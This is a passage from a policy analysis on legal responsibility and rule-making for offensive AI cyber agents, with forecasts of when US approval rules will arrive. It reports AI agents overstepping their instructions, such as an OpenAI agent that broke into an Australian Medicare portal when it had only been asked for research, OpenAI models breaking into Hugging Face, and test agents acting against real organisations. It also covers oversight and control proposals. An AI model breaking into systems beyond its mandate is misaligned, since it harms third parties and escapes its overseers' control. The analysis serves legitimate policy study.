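A government with a looser arrangement would have more room to deny responsibility. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the contra rebels' violations of the law of war merely because it had financed, organised and equipped them, and even selected their targets. It would have been responsible only if it had effective control of the operations in which the violations happened. If a state only gives a firm instructions and the firm goes beyond them, responsibility depends, under the International Law Commission's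 commentary, on whether the extra act was incidental to the mission or clearly outside it. Deleting a clinic's records from the server that the firm was told to wipe looks incidental. Breaking into a telephone company to steal a password for that server is harder to classify, and an agent with a broad goal could take many such steps in an afternoon.

The August memorandum's requirement to stop and report any overstep should limit the damage, but each report also gives the government a dated record that it never approved the act.

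The Medicare case involved a company's agent with no apparent link to a state. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and nothing suggests that an official asked for research on Australian medical spending. The United States could therefore be responsible only for failing to prevent harm. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice ruled that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace, and in 2015 UN members listed it only as a voluntary norm.

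Even if the rule binds the United States, the word "knowingly" is a problem for Australia, because Washington would have had to know about the agent in June, and OpenAI itself had no record of the breach until August at the latest. The harm was also small. The clearest way to hold such a company responsible is through the victim country's own criminal law and regulators, but Australia's criminal law apparently wasn't ready for an intrusion that no person ordered.

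### Three separate findings

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that investigators establish separately whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment, without treating proof of one as proof of another. OpenAI admitted that the system in the Medicare case was its own. The company presumably knows who deployed the agent, though the published timeline doesn't name anyone. Whoever gave the order had asked for research, and nobody commanded a break-in. Separate findings let a victim say all this without having to invent a culprit.

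The deployer usually holds the evidence for the last two findings. The technical case on Stuxnet has been rated strong, but 16 years after its discovery no public record shows which unit or commander authorised it. The finding on command also relies on the rules for war crimes, under which a commander answers for crimes that he knew or should have known about. In 2004 an appeals court for the former Yugoslavia rejected a looser reading of its statute, holding that awareness of any risk, however low, was not enough. A commander may know that an agent could stray onto a hospital's server but have no warning that it is about to. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court sets a broader test, so whether that commander would answer for the act remains open.

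To get the evidence out, the paper proposes that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive agent that could affect civilian systems. Of the six countries it examines, at most one, the United States, has intelligence committees that could lawfully receive such a notice today. Britain's committee can look into an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over, and Australia's may not examine particular operations at all. The paper favours the Canadian model, in which a minister can postpone a review but must give reasons, and the postponement ends with the operation.

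They also understate what Congress already receives. They contrast the quarterly cyber briefings with the 48-hour notice that American law requires for raids on named individuals, but the 2017 law on sensitive cyber operations sets the same deadline. A more serious weakness is that a notice written at authorisation can list only the effects that officials foresee, so it would not have included the hospital's server.

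### One causal step

In war, civilians are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian's act counts as direct if it causes harm in "one causal step" or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. Someone who plants a mine is taking part, even if it explodes a month later, but someone who makes mines in a factory is not.

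*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) argues that the direct causation test fails for AI agents. Its example is a volunteer hacker who tells a group of agents to attack the networks of a Russian military logistics company, then walks away. Over the next hours or days, the agents find the flaws, write the tools and decide when to strike. The harm is many steps removed from the volunteer's act, and he isn't part of a coordinated operation either, because there is no detailed plan and no other person carrying it out. The guidance therefore treats him like the factory worker, and Russian forces may not target him, although he deliberately launched an attack on their supplies.

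They distinguish agents from mines and computer worms such as Stuxnet because those devices carry out decisions a person has already made, while an agent makes new decisions based on what it finds.

One proposal is to measure how much the person decided at the start, on a five-level scale. At level one, the person specifies the computer, method, tool and time. At level five, the person asks only that the agents disrupt an army's fuel distribution, and the agents choose the installations, computers and methods. Companies that host agents could record the level for each job.

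The paper concedes that a volunteer running agents on a home computer would leave no such record, and that users could split a vague order into precise-looking pieces. Its example also fits the scale badly. The volunteer named a target organisation, which looks more like level four, where the existing test still works according to the paper. A lawyer could also argue that launching an agent at a chosen enemy is the one causal step, just as releasing a guided weapon is. The 2009 guidance isn't binding, so governments could adopt that reading without a new treaty.

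Military lawyers on the panel that the Lieber Institute described were less worried about agents, though they were discussing states and commanders rather than volunteers. They thought AI made existing duties more complex without changing them. A commander would have to watch for signs that a system was behaving in unintended ways, and a state could not transfer its legal duties to the company that built the system.

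### Ninety-seven days

The Medicare breach adds a kind of delay that the earlier measurements mostly miss, the time before the victim knows that anything has happened.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the breach | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | about 19 September | 92 |
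| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

These dates come from the tabled papers and the announcement. The papers are a better source for the date of the breach than Albanese, who in September said it happened on 18 July. Using his date would cut a month off every figure.

Ninety-seven days would put Australia near the middle of the seven cases of public attribution, which took from 23 days to almost a year. But the comparison makes the investigators look faster than they were, because OpenAI named itself. If the company had not reviewed its old records and disclosed what it found, Australia might still not know.

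The rules had still not caught up by 5 December, 169 days after the breach. The government took 144 days to accept the review's recommendations, but the one on reporting is only to "consider" making companies report AI safety incidents by a deadline. Like President Bush's 2002 order to write guidance on cyberattacks, it starts the work without deciding what the rules will be.

Much will depend on when the deadline starts. If it runs from the day a company discovers an incident, a strict rule would have shortened Australia's wait by at most the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. Shortening the 54 days before that would take a law that also requires companies to check promptly what their agents have done.

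## What the cyber record forecasts for AI agents

Australia's government intends to introduce legislation on AI incidents in 2027, but the US government has announced no date for a rule on its own offensive agents. One way to estimate a date is to measure how long the cyber rules took to follow capability and add that delay to the date agents became capable. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count.

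### An event somebody can check

"Rules for AI agents" is too vague to forecast, because the law of war and the UN Charter already cover anything an agent does. A checkable event would be the US government putting into force a published rule that names the official who may approve an offensive cyber operation by an AI agent and limits what the agent may decide alone.

Section 1632, the 2018 law on secret military cyber operations, names an approver but sets no limit on an agent. An update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, would probably count as a limit if it dropped the directive's exception for cyber tools. In April 2026 Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, said that existing military rules already govern the risk of an AI model hitting hospitals or schools, and that the command would never "unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool",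 according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). An assurance like this would not count as a limit, because his successor could drop it without telling anyone.

Novotny's view raises another problem for the forecast. If officials keep believing the existing rules are enough, the event may never happen, and no estimate based on past delays accounts for that possibility.

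### Adding the old delays

The lag for agents could be measured from the Claude campaign of September 2025, the first known use of an agent against real targets, though it was not an American operation. A possible American starting point is the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive operations, which Anthropic was helping with, according to June 2026 reports mentioned by Just Security. Other American agents are still in development. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document that Army Cyber Command circulated to potential contractors about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. The programme's agents would move through an enemy's systems by themselves, identify targets and neutralise them.

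The calculation is the same for every row of the table:

date of the rule = start date + past delay

For example, PPD-20 came 15 years and 7 months after the NSA got permission to develop attacks in March 1997, and the same delay counted from September 2025 ends in April 2041. In the rows that begin with Stuxnet's exposure, the delay for AI agents starts in November 2025, when Anthropic made the Claude campaign public.

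| Delay in the cyber record | Length | Clock for agents starts | Rule for agents due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 permission to NSPD-16 (2002) | 5 years 4 months | September 2025 | January 2031 |
| 1997 permission to NSPD-38 (2004) | 7 years 4 months | September 2025 | January 2033 |
| 1997 permission to PPD-20 (2012) | 15 years 7 months | September 2025 | April 2041 |
| 1997 permission to the 2018 changes | 21 years 5 months | September 2025 | February 2047 |
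| fast16 (2005) to PPD-20 | 7 years 2 months | September 2025 | November 2032 |
| Stuxnet's exposure (2010) to PPD-20 | 2 years 4 months | November 2025 | March 2028 |
| Stuxnet's exposure to the 2018 changes | 8 years 2 months | November 2025 | January 2034 |

The forecast dates run from March 2028 to February 2047, and this spread of almost 19 years is the main result. It comes from different definitions of the delay, not from bad data. Three of the rows end with the same document, PPD-20, but differ by 13 years because they start from different days. Better archives might shift each date a little, but a forecaster would still have to choose which delay to use, and anyone who quotes a single year has made that choice, probably without saying so.

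The January 2031 date is a poor forecast of a rule, since NSPD-16 only ordered officials to write one. The four rows that start in 1997 also compare different kinds of events, because the NSA got permission to develop attacks that year, whereas in September 2025 somebody used an agent to carry one out. The sabotage program fast16 is a closer match to the 2025 attack, and it gives November 2032.

Requiring the government to publish the rule makes a bigger difference. NSPD-38 and PPD-20 were secret, a leak doesn't count as publication, and the 2011 statute was unclear. Section 1632, in 2018, was the first clear approval rule that the public could read. A strict forecaster would therefore keep only the rows that end in 2018, which give forecasts of January 2034 and February 2047.

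A more lenient standard, which counts any secret approval rule, gives an earlier forecast. NSPD-38 was in force 13 months before the developers compiled fast16, and the same timing would have put the rule for agents in August 2024.

### Two rough checks

Between 2002 and 2018, presidents signed new directives on cyber operations after gaps of 24, 99 and 70 months. Those gaps average about 64 months, and 64 months from September 2025 is January 2031. The first row of the table gives the same date because the wait from March 1997 to NSPD-16 also lasted 64 months, which is a coincidence.

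The 64-month average is a weak basis for a forecast because it comes from only three gaps, which range from 24 to 99 months. Leaving out NSPD-16, which wasn't a rule, raises the average to about 85 months and moves the forecast to October 2032. The gaps also reflect how often presidents rewrite their cyber policy, which depends on elections as well as weapons. Counting 64 months from the last directive, in August 2018, gives a forecast of December 2023. By December 2026 the current gap had lasted 100 months, longer than any earlier gap, unless a secret directive has ended it.

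The other check uses only the time that has passed, following a rule of thumb that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularized in 1993. It assumes that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait for a rule, so there is a 50 per cent chance that today falls in the middle half. If a quarter of the wait is over, the rest will last three times as long as the part already gone, and if three quarters are over, it will last a third as long. Fifteen months have passed since September 2025, so the 50 per cent range is 5 to 45 more months, or May 2027 to September 2030.

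Gott had tried the rule on the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. He estimated that it would last about 2.7 to 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. The rule is less useful when a forecaster wants more certainty, because the range widens. For agents, the 95 per cent range runs from under two weeks to almost 49 years.

The range also depends on the start date as much as the table does. If the wait is counted from DARPA's contest in August 2016, the range becomes about three and a half to 31 more years. People are asking about rules for agents now because agents broke into so many systems this summer, so today isn't a random moment in the wait.

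### What should shorten the delay

Those break-ins are the best reason to expect a rule sooner for AI agents. Outsiders learned of Stuxnet only by accident, but in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each published accounts of their own models' break-ins. Baldoni (2026) calls these break-ins an early warning in *Fighting AI with AI*. Just Security also describes attacks that people did order, including a month-long operation against Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025 with help from Claude. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations.

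Secrecy kept most officials from learning about early cyber operations, and these disclosures remove much of that obstacle. They also make the dates counted from Stuxnet's exposure more relevant than those counted from 1997. But nearly all the public incidents involve companies or foreign hackers. They pressure governments to regulate AI developers, and a Pentagon official could reasonably see them as other people's failures.

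American officials also have rules to copy, which they mostly lacked in 1997. In July 2026 the Pentagon reissued its instruction on testing cyber weapons, the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), and cleared it for public release. It requires testing before use. In an emergency, a combatant commander, such as the one for the Pacific, may waive some of the tests, but never all of them, for a weapon used under the commander's own authority. The head of Cyber Command makes that decision for weapons used under Cyber Command's authority.

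A willing office could add a paragraph to the instruction requiring new tests whenever a developer retrains an agent's model. This would take a few months' work, though the previous revision took four and a half years. It would also leave a gap, because the instruction doesn't apply to the NSA's testing of its spying tools, and an agent that breaks into a system to spy can usually damage it too. Tests also show only whether a weapon works as designed, and someone else still has to decide whether to use it.

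The 2012 weapons directive also shows that the Pentagon can write a rule early. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive aimed to prevent failures caused by coding errors and enemy hacking, which are dangers for cyber agents too. But the directive still excludes cyber tools, so this precedent shortens the delay only if someone applies it to them.

### What should lengthen it

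While its rules for cyber operations lagged, the US government owned its cyber weapons and could change the rules with a signature, but private companies make the best AI agents. Baldoni points out that the company hosting an agent may have direct technical control over it when the government doesn't. He proposes that governments set thresholds in advance, below which companies may take small, reversible steps on their own systems, such as suspending an agent or revoking its access. Anything beyond that would need a public authority. This is sensible, but it adds companies to the kind of negotiation that four government departments couldn't finish in 2009.

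Companies also replace their models every few months. In response, Cyber Command is building systems that let its operators switch between models from any developer, possibly including open-source Chinese ones, according to Axios. An approval tied to a named model would soon be useless. A rule would have to cover any model an operator might use, which is harder to write and agree on.

Senior officials mostly want to adopt agents quickly. In April the Pentagon's cyber policy chief told Congress that it was "imperative we adopt and integrate frontier AI at speed" (Sutton, 2026). Foreign competition strengthens the case for speed. AISI estimated this summer that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading closed models in cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If a rival can download a similar agent within half a year, an official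 who proposes new limits on American agents has to explain why the United States should wait.

Fast growth in AI capability could either delay rules or speed them up. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI is developing faster than people can adapt their policies, and that nobody knows the upper limit of what agents can do. That uncertainty makes officials reluctant to set a limit. But stronger agents will probably cause worse accidents, and an accident, Agent.btz in 2008, prompted officials to act on cyber operations.

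Secrecy affects the published rule most. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that open the way for their models to run on classified networks. An agent that misbehaves there won't prompt a parliamentary inquiry. The August 2026 memorandum on private companies also puts part of the workflow for approving operations in a classified annex. In the cyber record, the first clear public rule came 14 years after NSPD-38 and 70 months after PPD-20. Officials may well have a secret rule on agents already and not publish one until the 2030s.

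### Counting the delay in doublings

A two-year delay matters more if the technology changes quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures how fast AI models are improving at hacking. AISI staff estimate how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the leading models. Its previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every 8 months.

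To convert a delay, divide it by the doubling time:

| Delay | Doublings at 4.7 months | Doublings at 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 28 months (Stuxnet's exposure to PPD-20) | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 64 months (average gap between directives) | 13.6 | 8.0 |
| 98 months (Stuxnet's exposure to 2018) | 20.9 | 12.3 |
| 187 months (1997 to PPD-20) | 39.8 | 23.4 |
| 257 months (1997 to 2018) | 54.7 | 32.1 |

Six doublings multiply the length of a task by about 60. On that trend, the task length of 16 minutes in September 2025 would grow to about 22 hours by March 2028 and about 20 months of an expert's full-time work by January 2031. By January 2034 it would reach about 340 years of work, which shows that the curve can't reasonably be extended that far. AISI warns that the curve is not a prediction.

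By spring 2026 the curve was already too low. Extended from 16 minutes, it predicts tasks of less than an hour by May. That month AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each eight hours or more, on every attempt. The test is no longer useful for the strongest models. AISI had published no newer doubling time by late November, so its latest figure predates the OpenAI models' success in December, which Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

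Other estimates differ, but not by enough for a slow rule to keep up. Dropping any single model from AISI's data changes its estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested ten security professionals, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, capabilities would still double almost five times in 28 months. AISI also capped the computing each model could use, and later found that such fixed limits can make models look less capable than they are.

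Doubling the length of the tasks AI can complete doesn't double its military usefulness, though. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that AI makes attacks more efficient without making them much more effective. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they took 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face's defenders spotted them quickly with help from their own agents. A state that needs to stay hidden in a foreign army's network for a year couldn't work like that. AISI's hardest network had no active defenders, so the December result doesn't refute him on this point. His claim that AI lacks creativity looks weaker, since the models had to do original security research to get through.

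The doublings matter most for how officials write the rule. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires a yearly review of the weapons directive, and at 4.7 months per doubling, the length of task an agent can handle grows about sixfold between reviews. A rule that lists what agents can and can't do will be wrong by the next review, while one that confines an agent to 48 hours and one army's network doesn't depend on the agent's ability.

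### One case is a small sample

The seven rows of the first table all come from one government's handling of one technology, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Writers also picked that technology partly because its rules were late. Other histories would give different forecasts, such as September 2028 if we used atomic weapons, whose approval policy took about three years. In other cases the rule came first, as with Japan's law on active cyber defence, the ban on blinding lasers and the Pentagon's own weapons directive.

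These comparisons are also hand-picked. Some can no longer serve as forecasts, because the rule came first in those cases and the rule for AI agents is already 15 months late. The slower cases that remain are too few to average.

The length of the cyber delay also depended on particular disputes, such as the one over covert action, which Congress has since settled. Agents will produce their own, for instance over who controls a company's model in wartime. The more defensible use of the record is to watch for the kinds of events that ended past delays, usually an incident, a new president or an act of Congress.

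### A range for each question

Each range here is a judgement that starts from the cyber dates and is meant to have about a 50% chance of containing the right answer.

| Question | Event | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves? | a published US rule naming who may approve an offensive agent, with limits on the agent | March 2028 to January 2034 |
| How much harm? | a published US rule on when an agent must stop for a new estimate of harm | May 2028 to September 2036 |
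| Who is responsible? | a national law making a company tell its agent's victim by a fixed deadline | late 2027 to 2030 |

**Approval.** Both ends of the range count from public exposure, since agents have been public for a year. The early end assumes that the government moves as fast as it did in reaching PPD-20 and this time publishes the result. The late end assumes a wait as long as the one for section 1632. The chance of an earlier rule is perhaps one in five, because the overdue update of the weapons directive could appear any week and might cover cyber tools. The chance of a later rule or none is about three in ten. The range also fits the election calendar, since a president who takes office in January 2029 and moves at Trump's pace (19 months) or Obama's (45 months) would sign between August 2030 and October 2032. A secret rule will probably come sooner, more likely than not by the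 end of 2027.

**Harm.** An agent that wrecks a dam has used force just as a bomber would, so that case needs no forecast. The missing rule concerns an agent that changes its method partway through an operation. Pentagon lawyers had worked out the effects test for cyber operations 32 months after the 1997 permission. Counting the same interval from September 2025 gives May 2028 for lawyers to work out the missing rule. The Pentagon put the effects test into its manual 32 months after PPD-20, and adding that interval to the latest forecast date for approval gives September 2036 for the new rule to enter the manual. Governments have left open for 357 months whether severe harm without physical damage, such as a stock market crash, counts as force. Gott's rule gives another 10 to 89 years before they settle it, a range too wide to be useful.

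Rules on company responsibility will probably come first, because companies can't claim state secrecy and Australia already plans a bill, though it hasn't committed to a reporting deadline. President Bush's 2002 order to write guidance took 24 months to produce a directive. The same wait from November 2026 would end in November 2028, near the middle of the forecast range.

A standard of evidence for accusing another state is much further off, and agents will make it harder to agree on one. Baldoni notes that investigators now have to establish whether someone ordered the harm or the agent caused it on its own, malfunctioned, or was hijacked. An accused government can claim a malfunction or hijacking without denying that the agent was its own. States have gone almost 30 years without a standard, so agreement before the late 2030s would be surprising.

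### Signs that would move these dates

- **The updated weapons directive.** If it covers cyber agents, the approval question is nearly settled for the military. If it keeps the exclusion, the early end of the range should move back at least a year, to the next annual review.
- **The new programme for private companies.** Its first report is due by 8 February 2027. Just Security proposes that senior officials certify each AI system before a company uses it, and that the programme tell Congress about each decision. Adopting that would give company-run agents a named approver years ahead of the forecast.
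- **Which companies join it.** If the large ones stay out, as Bailey expects, officials will have few operations to learn from, as Cyber Command did before 2016.
- **A move from defence to attack.** The Army's agents have so far worked on its own network, and its cyber chief says the command is constantly refining human oversight, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. If ECHOTRIBBLE goes into use while that oversight is still a matter of internal practice, the late end of the approval range becomes more likely.
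- **A new doubling time from AISI.** A shorter one wouldn't change any date, but it would raise the cost of waiting.
- **A public accident with an American military agent.** This would probably move the dates more than anything else. Stuxnet's escape is the nearest precedent.
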